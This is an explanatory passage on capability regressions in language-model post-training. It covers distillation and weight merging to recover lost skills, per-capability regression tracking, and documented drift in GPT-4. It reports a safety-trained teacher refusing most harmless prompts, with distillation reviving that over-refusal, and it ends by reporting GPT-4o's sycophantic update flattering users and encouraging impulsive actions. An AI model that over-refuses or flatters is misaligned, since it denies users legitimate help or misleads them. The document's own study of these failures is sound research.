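Careful ordering did not prevent every loss. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often shortened the model's written reasoning, for example, which could hurt its mathematics. To repair such losses, Yang and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the best validation score in each domain and use it as a teacher. The current model, the student, answers a prompt, and the teacher for that domain scores every token y_t in the answer:

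score = ln p_teacher(y_t) − ln p_student(y_t)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on what the student has generated so far. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student does, the score is positive and training makes that token more probable, whereas a lower probability from the teacher leads training to make it less probable.

Suppose a student ends a line with a rhyme 10 per cent of the time, while its teacher, an earlier checkpoint, would do so 80 per cent of the time. If the only choices are a single rhyming word and a single unrhymed one, the rhyming word scores ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08, and the unrhymed word scores ln(0.2/0.9), or about −1.50. The student therefore gets a useful signal even from the unrhymed lines it usually writes. Its average score is 0.1 × 2.08 − 0.9 × 1.50, or about −1.15, which is the negative of the KL divergence KL(student‖teacher).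 Raising the average score to zero would make the student rhyme as often as the teacher.

GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same score, so it cannot show which line of a poem failed to rhyme.

The main experiments used three teachers. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, taken before any reinforcement learning. The preference teacher was a copy of that checkpoint that had gone through RLHF separately. The third teacher came from the instruction-following and multi-domain stages. Because all three came from the same SFT model, they shared the student's vocabulary. Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps, with 512 answers per step.

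The choice of teachers limits what this method can restore. If no benchmark measures rhyme, nobody will pick a checkpoint because it rhymes well. The skill can still return, but only if a chosen teacher happens to have it and some of the training prompts ask for verse.

### How much does distillation recover?

Most of the published evidence from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* concerns how quickly distillation raises scores. Distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps. From the same starting point, RLHF reached 81.7 after 100 steps and 80.7 after 160. On creative writing, the score rose from 40.6 to 71.0 with distillation and to 71.2 with 160 steps of RLHF.

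Those figures exclude the training of the preference teacher, which itself required RLHF. They also don't measure how much of the improvement was recovery. The paper does not give the SFT model's ArenaHard scores, and the teacher had learned from RLHF that the student had not received, so much of the gain may have been new learning.

Mathematics is a better test of recovery because the teacher was an earlier version of the student. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. The competition has 30 problems, so the student recovered about two thirds of a problem through distillation.

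The main text gives scores at only a few other points in the sequence. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 83.1 per cent after the first stage and 82.9 at the end. Its net loss over the six later stages was therefore only 0.2 percentage points, although the score could have fallen further and recovered in between.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which fine-tuning an assistant on internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79. Distilling from the earlier version on unrelated prompts raised the score to 83.

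Chen, Ou and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on role-play dialogue (*Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, 2026). They then trained a student model with two teachers, the original model for general prompts and the role-play model for dialogue. One version mixed both kinds of prompt in every update. The other alternated three updates on general prompts with one on dialogue, and concentrated on answers where student and teacher disagreed most.

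| Test | Original | After role-play training | Mixed distillation | Alternating distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of nine general tests | 53.4 | 30.9 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 79.5 | 31.5 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| Instruction following | 83.2 | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Creative writing | 65.8 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 33.3 |

Mixed distillation recovered 57 per cent of the average loss and the alternating version recovered 81 per cent, while role-play scores rose slightly with both. Creative writing recovered much less than logic, with even the better method restoring under half of the loss.

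Recovery was uneven in a second experiment too. Training a larger Qwen model on medical questions cut its instruction-following score from 84.7 to 49.0, and mixed distillation did not restore it, leaving the score at 48.1. The general prompts in both experiments came from a public dataset because the developers of the original models had not released their training prompts. Some of the failures may have occurred because those prompts did not match the lost skills well. A laboratory repairing its own model can usually avoid this problem by reusing its old prompts.

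### Repairing at the end or combining specialists

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* places distillation in the middle of the pipeline, so no later step repairs damage from the last four stages. *GLM-5* (2026) places it last and reports that training on separate objectives in sequence can gradually weaken earlier skills. In this final stage, the finished checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, and the prompts come from those teachers' reinforcement learning data. The student writes only one answer per prompt because the teacher's score replaces the usual comparison within a group of answers.

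Other laboratories avoid much of the sequence by training specialists separately and then distilling them all into one student at once. Qiu describes such joint stages in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and in DeepSeek-V4. Xiaomi also includes the student's own starting version among the teachers. This copy can preserve skills that no specialist covers, but it cannot restore skills the student lost before the stage began.

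In DeepSeek-V4, joint distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed domains. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek compares student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at each position, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares them only on the token the student chose. The fuller comparison gives a less noisy signal, but DeepSeek had to build special systems to schedule the teachers and reconstruct their outputs.

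Ma and colleagues, cited by Qiu, compared joint distillation with sequential reinforcement learning on the same domains. On a scale where 0 is the starting student and 1 matches each domain's specialist, joint distillation scored 0.937 and sequential reinforcement learning scored 0.775. The methods differ in both the order of training and the kind of feedback, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning on all domains at once would also have beaten sequential reinforcement learning.

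Sequential training remains in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model, has eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint.

### A controlled comparison

According to Qiu, neither GLM-5's report nor those on joint distillation compare the two approaches with the same amount of training. He does so in a small experiment. He distilled five public specialists into the 1.5-billion-parameter student they had been trained from, in the order logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following.

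He then tried two ways to protect the earlier skills. In the first, each stage also included prompts from earlier domains. The student generated new answers to these prompts, and the model from the end of the previous stage scored them. Unlike ordinary replay, this method needs old prompts but no old answers. The second added a final recovery stage like GLM-5's, with a saved checkpoint from every stage as a teacher. For comparison, he also trained on all five domains together.

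| Method | Old models the developer must keep | Steps | Average of 14 tests | Average with balanced safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequence only | None | 104 | 42.87 | 45.84 |
| Replay, small budget shared by all earlier domains | Previous stage | 132 | 46.66 | 48.51 |
| Replay, 7 steps per earlier domain in each stage | Previous stage | 174 | 48.95 | 47.53 |
| Sequence, then recovery | Every stage | 139 | 48.64 | 46.89 |
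| All five specialists together, two passes | All specialists | 208 | 49.02 | 47.60 |

The last three methods are tied on the ordinary average, because their scores differ by less than about half a point, which is within the evaluation noise. So a developer who had kept only the previous model could do as well as one who had kept every earlier model. Doubling the length of the recovery stage did not help.

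The results look different in the last column, because the ordinary average gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. The safety specialist refused far too often, complying with only 25 per cent of the harmless prompts in one test. The student complied with 95 per cent of them after sequential training alone, but with only 16 to 27 per cent when training included the larger replay budget or a recovery stage, because distillation had brought back the teacher's excessive refusals along with its skill. When Qiu gave refusal and compliance equal weight, the gain from recovery shrank from 5.8 points to 1.1, and the small replay budget scored highest of these five methods.

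Answer format also distorted the measured losses, as it did in TRACE. After three stages of sequential training, the student scored 7.4 points lower on a reasoning test because it had started putting its answers in a box, which the scoring program did not read. When Qiu counted the boxed answers, the student had gained about 2 points.

Both methods require more training or storage as the number of stages grows. With seven replay steps per earlier domain, the fifteenth stage would need 98 steps of replay alongside 21 steps on new material. A recovery stage for 15 domains would take only 105 steps, but the developer would have to store 15 models. Both methods also slightly lowered the score on the newest domain. The experiment used one small student and one order of domains, so the ranking could change in a large assistant.

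### When one domain dominates

Distillation from several teachers can also fail because one domain receives too little of the training. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, in mathematics, code and instruction following, from the same 3-billion-weight SFT model. They then distilled all three into another copy of that model. Plain distillation achieved only 36 per cent of the specialists' average gain over the SFT model. (The paper calls this share "recovery", but the student had never had these skills to lose.)

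Instruction following suffered most. It made up 20 per cent of the prompts but only 1 per cent of the answer tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens while mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500. The training loss was averaged over tokens, so long answers dominated it.

Gao and colleagues first weighted the tokens so that each domain counted equally. This raised the overall score by 1.17 points, nearly all from instruction following. They then shifted training towards the domains where the student still differed most from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Together, the three changes raised the student's share of the specialists' gain from 36 to 83 per cent.

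The loss formula in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers. A short answer therefore counts as much as a long one, which should avoid the largest problem that Gao and colleagues found.

Conflict between teachers seems to have mattered less in their experiment. The teachers' probabilities for the student's chosen token differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.6 per cent of tokens, and training without the tokens where they differed most made the results worse. But Chen, Ou and colleagues found that updates to restore general skills mostly pushed the weights in the opposite direction from those to preserve role-play. Their role-play teacher had lost much of its general ability, so it probably differed from the general teacher far more than the specialist teachers in the other experiment differed from one another.

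A second group got different results from the same SFT model and specialists. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, found almost no difference between plain and balanced distillation:

| Method | Gao and colleagues | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT model | 25.67 | 24.92 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains together | 28.96 | – |
| Plain distillation | 28.05 | 31.36 |
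| Balanced distillation | 31.24 | 31.39 |
| Specialists' weight changes added together | 30.46 | 31.48 |
| Weight changes added, then distillation | – | 32.22 |
| Three separate specialists, each tested on its own domain | 32.35 | 31.10 |

In the second study, plain distillation already matched the specialists, so balancing had little left to improve. The studies differed in training length and perhaps in other settings, but nobody has explained why their results differ. It is therefore uncertain how much balancing helps, although the first study clearly had too few instruction-following tokens.

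In the first study, reinforcement learning on all three domains together beat plain distillation but scored 2.3 points below balanced distillation. Neither study applied reinforcement learning to the domains one after another, so they leave the comparison between joint and sequential training largely untested.

### Averaging weights instead

Unlike distillation, averaging the weights of two checkpoints needs no prompts, answers or further training. To see why it can work, suppose the loss on each skill grows with the square of the distance from that skill's best weights, and training has moved the model from the old skill's best weights to the new skill's. At the midpoint, each loss has risen only a quarter as much as it would at the other skill's best weights. Averaging therefore undoes three quarters of the damage to the old skill and keeps three quarters of the gain on the new one.

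Real losses may not have such a shape, but early experiments were encouraging. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model from before and after RLHF. At a given reward, this preserved more of the older skills than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. Averaging also worked better than a KL penalty when they trained with PPO. But averaging lowered the reward, so developers still had to choose how much of the new behaviour to give up.

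Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat replay of pretraining text on two of three kinds of test. One was translation, and the other was common-sense questions according to the paper's results section but reading comprehension according to its introduction. They replayed four times as much text as they used for RLHF, but this was only about 0.03 per cent of the pretraining data and may not have covered some skills.

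Some pipelines now average weights between stages. *GLiDE* (2026) runs five short training rounds on a model that chooses among fixed options, and averages each new checkpoint equally with the one it started from. This halves the change made in each round but leaves the changes from earlier rounds intact. *Limite 1B* (2026), which trains a small reasoning model, places two short SFT stages between its second and third reinforcement learning runs. It averages the result of the first SFT stage with the checkpoint from the second reinforcement learning run, and the result of the second SFT stage with that average. This may limit the overwriting that SFT can cause when it follows reinforcement learning.

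Developers can also combine several specialists by adding their weight changes to the shared starting model. In the table above, this method did better than plain distillation in both studies. A simple average of the specialists' weights scored much lower in the first study, at 27.87, because averaging three models keeps only a third of each one's changes.

Qiu also obtained his highest scores by merging. He used TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes from each specialist and resolves conflicts in their direction. Merging all five specialists gave an average score of 52.29, more than 3 points above the best model he trained by distillation. The conditions were unusually favourable, since every specialist came from the student and differed from it by at most 0.5 per cent, measured by the size of the weights.

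Merging the specialists one at a time, as a developer would if they became available one by one, still gave an average of 50.42. Despite this high average, the merged model lost most of what it had gained from the safety specialist. It responded safely to only 19.6 per cent of the harmful prompts in one test, compared with 91.1 per cent for distillation with the larger replay budget.

Results for released models are also mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging slightly improved one model but left another repeating words. Merging also requires models with the same architecture, whereas a distillation teacher can have a different architecture as long as it uses the same vocabulary.

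Developers can combine merging and distillation. Yang, Wang and colleagues started distillation from the merged specialists, and the resulting model scored 32.22, compared with 31.53 when they started from the SFT model. Distillation raised the merged model's scores in mathematics and instruction following but lowered its code score by 1.1 points, even though code received the largest share of the training weight.

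## How are regressions tracked capability by capability between checkpoints?

The basic tool is a table with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each capability. Developers run the same tests on every checkpoint and look down the columns for falls. In this invented example, the scores are percentages:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Rhyming verse | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
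| SFT | 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Round 1 | 64 | 53 | 73 | 78 | 67 |
| Round 2 | 68 | 57 | 75 | 76 | 69 |
| Round 3 | 71 | 61 | 78 | 74 | 71 |

The average score rises by two points in every round, while the rhyming score falls by two. A rule that flagged any fall of three points since the previous checkpoint would never flag rhyming, even though its score has fallen six points in total. Developers therefore need to compare each checkpoint with much earlier ones as well as with the previous one.

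### Choosing the columns

*CapTrack*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Thomson Reuters and several universities, offers a ready-made set of columns. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, and coping with rephrased questions, shifts of subject and other languages |
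| What it does by default | Whether it answers or refuses, how much relevant information it gives, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are |
| How it executes instructions | Keeping to constraints, producing valid structured output, using tools, staying consistent over several turns, handling long texts and citing sources |

One benchmark can supply columns in all three groups. For the school math problems in GSM8K, the first group includes the share the model solves, the second how often it refuses to try, and the third whether it can put the answer in a required JSON format. A model that still solves the problems but breaks the format loses points only in the third group. Earlier experiments, such as TRACE, often did not separate failures to solve the problem from failures to follow the format.

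*CapTrack* reports results as percentage changes from the starting model's score and sorts them into five bands. A fall of less than 1 per cent counts as none, 1 to 5 per cent as minor, 5 to 10 as moderate, 10 to 20 as major, and more than 20 as catastrophic. Because the changes are relative, the same loss in points is a larger percentage fall for a model with a lower starting score. A fall from 40 to 35 is 12.5 per cent, or major, while a fall from 80 to 75 is 6.25 per cent, or moderate.

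Fourteen of the 52 metrics use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. It makes small decisions, such as whether the evidence supports a single claim, and a fixed rule combines them into a score. When the researchers repeated the scoring with other judges, the measured changes varied by a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on average.

### What CapTrack found

The researchers took seven existing assistant models (three Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma) with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical data, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The SFT mixture had 60,000 examples, half from the target field, and the DPO mixture had 126,000 pairs, 40 per cent from that field.

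The main example is the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on legal data. Its multilingual score, which comes from mathematics problems and reading questions in 13 languages, fell by 16.4 per cent. Its scores rose by 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7 per cent on the instruction-following test IFEval, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have missed the drop.

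SFT on legal data changed the three families by very different amounts. These figures are average percentage changes:

| Capability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage of the key points | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

The largest falls were mostly in default behaviour, but multilingual performance also fell by up to 29.4 per cent in the Llama models. Larger models were consistently more stable only at citing sources.

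Some of these changes may be improvements, and *CapTrack* leaves that judgement to the developer. A law firm, for example, might want shorter answers with fewer bullet points. One test removes the question by cutting the last 100 tokens from a long prompt, then counts a refusal as a failure. Gemma's score on this test fell by 54.9 per cent after SFT, but declining to answer when the question is missing is not obviously a fault.

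DPO changed the models much less than SFT did. When the researchers matched the amount of data, the mix of subjects, the learning rate and the batch size, the average change was −12.7 per cent for SFT and −2.7 per cent for DPO. In the main legal experiments, DPO also improved scores on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, more than SFT did in five of the seven models, so its smaller losses weren't just a result of learning less.

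*CapTrack* suggests that DPO's reference model limits how far training can move the weights. This may explain an apparent conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In a smaller trial with three models, GRPO caused about as much forgetting as DPO on average, though one Llama model got noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to formats.

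Running DPO after SFT recovered some of the losses. In the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent, and coverage went from a 14.1 per cent loss to a 4.8 per cent gain. The researchers caution that a score may recover through a superficial fix, such as padding, so developers should also read some of the answers.

The general half of the SFT mixture was meant to work as replay. Removing it reduced forgetting in some columns and increased it in others. Because its examples came from public datasets rather than the models' earlier training data, this result provides little evidence about the effect of replaying the original data.

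### Two negative flip rates

A capability's score shows only the net change between checkpoints, which can hide many changes to individual items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 18 questions. The new version missed 277 questions that the old one had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 259 that the old one had missed.

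Researchers calculate a negative flip rate from such counts in two ways. Some, including Yan and colleagues, who introduced the measure, divide by all items, which gives 277/3,000, or 9.2 per cent. Sheng and Lu divide by the 951 items the old model got right, which gives 29.1 per cent. Multiplying the second rate by the old model's accuracy gives the first. Anyone comparing rates from different papers has to check which denominator each paper uses.

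The first rate can make a severe loss look small if the old model was weak. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) updated a small model, Phi 1, to Phi 1.5 and fine-tuned both on school mathematics. Negative flips made up 2.0 per cent of all items, but Phi 1 had solved only 3.4 per cent of all items, so Phi 1.5 failed about 59 per cent of the items Phi 1 had solved. Overall accuracy still rose from 3.4 to 30 per cent. Harmon and colleagues tried to correct for lucky guesses, which neither rate does.

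Open-ended answers aren't simply right or wrong, so researchers need another definition of a flip. For summaries, Echterhoff and colleagues count any fall in ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Since even a tiny fall counts, between a third and just over half of the summaries regressed in each update. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a flip when a judge rates the new model's answer below the old one's. The flip rate depends heavily on the judge. For one model trained with DPO, it was 55.9 per cent with a reward model as judge, 39.9 with GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1 with Llama 3 70B.

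### Telling a loss from chance

The numbers of lost and gained items also show whether a fall is larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose a new checkpoint loses 40 of 500 items and gains 25, a net fall of 15 items or 3 points. If the two checkpoints were equally good, each of the 65 changed items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference between losses and gains would then have a standard deviation of √65, or about 8.06. Dividing the observed difference by this number gives:

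z = (40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) = 15/√65 ≈ 1.86

This calculation is McNemar's test. A z of at least 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level, and this fall is just short of that threshold. A test that checks only for falls has a threshold of 1.64 and would flag it, so developers should choose the test before they see the results.

The same fall of 3 points would be much stronger evidence if the model had lost 20 items and gained 5, because z would be 15/√25, or 3.0. Two average scores are therefore not enough to judge a fall. More items would also strengthen the evidence, since z would be 2.63 with 1,000 items and the original rates of loss and gain. Columns with few items can reveal only severe losses. If a model gains nothing, it has to lose at least six items, half of a 12-poem test, before an exact two-sided test reaches the 5 per cent level.

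A skill may have declined even if the measured drop is not significant at the 5 per cent level. In the first example, the best estimate is still a loss of 3 points, so it makes sense to test more items.

Testing many capabilities separately can produce false alarms. If a developer tests 20 independent capabilities at the 5 per cent significance level and none has changed, an average of one will falsely appear to have changed, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. With a two-sided test, about half of these false alarms will look like gains.

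One remedy is to test each column at the 0.25 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent. But z must then reach about 3.02, so even a capability that lost 20 items and gained 5 would narrowly miss the threshold. It is usually better to retest any flagged capability on new items, because a chance result seldom recurs.

The severity bands in *CapTrack* describe the size of a change, not how certain it is. HumanEval, one of its coding tests, has 164 problems. If a model solves 82 of them and its successor solves 81, the score falls by 1.2 per cent, which is enough to put the change in the minor band.

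### Training the new model to stay compatible

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *MUSCLE* describes a method for developers who fine-tune someone else's base model for a task and have to repeat the work when a new base model comes out. They first fine-tune the new base model as usual, then continue training it on the same data with two teachers, the old fine-tuned model and the new one. At each token, if the model in training already ranks the correct token first, it learns to match the new teacher's probabilities. Otherwise it learns to match the old teacher's.

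The results varied with the models and the test. All figures are percentages, and the flip rates are shares of all items:

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, compatible update | Flips, ordinary | Flips, compatible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag (common sense) | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
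| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag, the method worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate, as in the Llama update, where it cut flips by 41 per cent. It did little on those tests when the new model was much better. On GSM8K, however, the largest cut, 29 per cent, came in the update from Phi 1.5 to the much more accurate Phi 2. Learning from the very weak Phi 1 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3 points.

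Even the Llama result overstates the gain in compatibility, because negative flips fell partly as a result of the model making fewer errors overall. Negative flips made up 38 per cent of the new model's errors after the ordinary update and 30 per cent after the compatible one. If that share had stayed at 38 per cent, the compatible model's higher accuracy would still have cut the flip rate to about 7.8 per cent, accounting for roughly three fifths of the actual reduction.

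*FlipGuard* applies a similar idea to preference training. It adds a penalty to PPO or DPO, but only on examples where the new model seems to have become worse than the SFT model:

total loss = usual loss − γ · F · ln π(y | x)

F is 1 when there is a flip and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small weight, usually 0.01. In PPO, a flip occurs when the reward model scores the SFT model's answer higher than the new model's by more than a small margin, and y is the SFT model's answer. In DPO, a flip occurs when the preferred answer is less probable than under the SFT model, and y is that preferred answer. The penalty counters the weakness of DPO described earlier, that its loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

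Zhu and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to every example. These results are for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model trained with DPO on general preference data, with GPT-4 Turbo comparing its answers with the SFT model's:

| Training | Worse than SFT | Better than SFT | GSM8K score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT only | – | – | 39.87 |
| DPO | 39.9 | 35.4 | 5.45 |
| DPO, penalty on every example | 32.2 | 41.5 | 24.03 |
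| DPO, penalty only on flips | 31.9 | 45.9 | 24.72 |

Here the penalty itself accounted for most of the drop in flips, and restricting it to flips mainly raised the win rate. The restriction mattered more for summaries, where DPO's flip rate fell from 48.2 to 34.1 per cent with the full penalty and to 23.1 per cent with the restricted one. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, however, the restricted penalty lowered both the flip rate and the win rate, which fell from 50.0 to 44.1 per cent.

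Neither method is certain to preserve a skill like rhyming. With PPO, the penalty in *FlipGuard* does not apply if the reward model rates an unrhymed poem as highly as a rhymed one. *MUSCLE*'s method needs no reward model, but it can pass on the old model's rhyming only if the training data include verse.

### Predicting which items will regress

If developers could predict which requests a new model was likely to get wrong, they could send those requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the newer model was so much stronger. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code.

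The simplest sign is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. Other signs compare the old and new models, for instance by how much more probable the new answer is under the new model than under the old one. The researchers scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item that did not flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

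No sign was best for every task or every update. Among the items the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.42, worse than guessing, on HumanEval's programming problems for the Gemma update. Comparing the probabilities of the new answer improved predictions on harder mathematics for three of the five updates, and on MBPP, another coding test, for four. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

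The high scores on MMLU-Pro also depend on knowing which items the old model got right. A deployed system lacks this information, and on all items the confidence scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence identifies questions the new model is likely to get wrong, but the old model got many of those wrong too.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests to the old model. In the Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 update, using confidence to pick those requests caught 40 per cent of the flips on GSM8K. For Llama 3 to 3.1 on MBPP, a comparison between versions caught 30.8 per cent, but overall accuracy stayed the same because the old model got some items wrong that the new one would have got right. Only the Gemma update on HumanEval gave a clear gain, of 1.8 points (three problems out of 164). They chose the signs after seeing the results, so a real system would probably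 do worse.

These signs may help pick out answers for a person to check, but they are too weak to replace running the old and new models on the same test items.

### What a fixed suite cannot catch

A fixed test suite cannot show the loss of a skill it does not test. *CapTrack*, for example, does not measure rhyme. It gives models open-ended prompts, but mostly to measure features such as length, hedging and formatting, and an unrhymed poem can match a rhymed one on all of these.

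A column can also cover less than its name suggests. The multilingual score covers 13 languages, so a loss confined to Welsh would not appear in it. Combinations of skills are even harder to cover. A model might still be able to write Swahili and valid JSON separately but no longer manage both in one answer, and separate columns for the two skills would not show that loss.

Repeated use also makes a suite less informative. If developers use the same scores to choose checkpoints and adjust training data for many rounds, they will tend to protect the tested skills at the expense of others. They will also favour checkpoints that happened to do well on those test items. New items reduce this problem, but their scores cannot be compared with earlier scores unless the developers have kept the earlier checkpoints and can retest them.

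New prompts written by people can cover tasks that no one planned to test. Meta's side-by-side checks of Llama 2 had this advantage, though their overall win rate could still hide the loss of a skill such as rhyming. Some regressions are discovered only after release, when users make requests that neither the test suite nor the annotators covered.

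## What have updates to deployed models shown?

People outside a company can often show that its released model has got worse at something, but they can rarely show why. They see the model's answers but not its training data, reward or earlier checkpoints, and the developer can change those answers without training the model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two date-stamped versions of GPT-4 in OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. They gave both versions the same prompts, used the default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and set a low temperature to reduce randomness.

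One test asked whether a number was prime. Another asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1, as with 13, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1. For code, the researchers sent answers to 50 easy LeetCode problems to that site's automatic judge. These figures, from the revised version of the paper, are percentages correct:

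| Test | Condition | March | June |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prime or composite | Prompt asks only for an answer | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| | Prompt asks for step-by-step working | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting happy numbers | Prompt asks only for an answer | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| | Prompt asks for step-by-step working | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Code | As the model wrote it | 52 | 10 |
| | With non-code text removed | 52 | 70 |

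The June version did not show its working when asked to. Its answers to the prime questions averaged 4 characters, down from 638 for the March version. When prompted only for an answer, it scored 8.6 points lower than the March version on primes but 5 points higher on happy numbers, so most of the loss came from no longer writing out the steps. On the coding problems, it put formatting marks around its programs, which prevented the judge from running them. With the marks removed, it solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version.

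The June version followed some other requests far less often. It answered 22.1 per cent of the questions in an opinion survey, down from 97.6. When told to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, it complied 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 99.5, mostly because it capitalised the answer.

Accuracy rose on some other tasks and fell on others. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent, partly because the March version had not written its commands in the form the search program expected. On a medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, and 12.2 per cent of the answers changed. Between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent of all answers therefore went from right to wrong.

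Chance does not explain changes this large. Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8 per cent of answers changed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, compared with 27 per cent between the two versions.

### Lost capability or changed behaviour?

The prime test in the first version of the paper used only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that people were mistaking changed behaviour for lost capability. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. A model that switches from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "composite" falls from 100 per cent to zero on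 a test made only of primes, without becoming worse at arithmetic. They also objected that the code test checked whether programs ran as written, not whether they were correct once cleaned up.

The revised paper addressed both points. It added 500 composites, and the March version still scored 84 per cent, far above chance. The choice of composites probably explains why the two teams got different results. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a prime factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95 per cent of the composites in that range have a prime factor below 30, and about two thirds can be identified from their last digit because they are divisible by 2 or 5. The March version may have identified easy composites and guessed on hard ones. The June version labelled nearly 99 per cent of all the numbers composite.

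The two teams also disagreed about the March version's written reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that it listed the primes it needed to check and then gave a result without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct, though they also found the false statement that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 in its output.

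The critics were right that these tests do not show a capability disappearing, and the cleaned-up code results suggest an improvement. But they were too confident in arguing more broadly that models acquire capabilities in pretraining and should largely keep them through fine-tuning. The controlled experiments with facts and grammar described earlier showed that long fine-tuning can erode a skill as well as hide it.

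Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in an October talk that the capability now required slightly different prompts, which matters to users whose old prompts have stopped working. Software built on the API could also break, and OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought users were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, and complained about the lack of release notes. Without them, outsiders could not tell what OpenAI had changed between March and June.

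### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained much more after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

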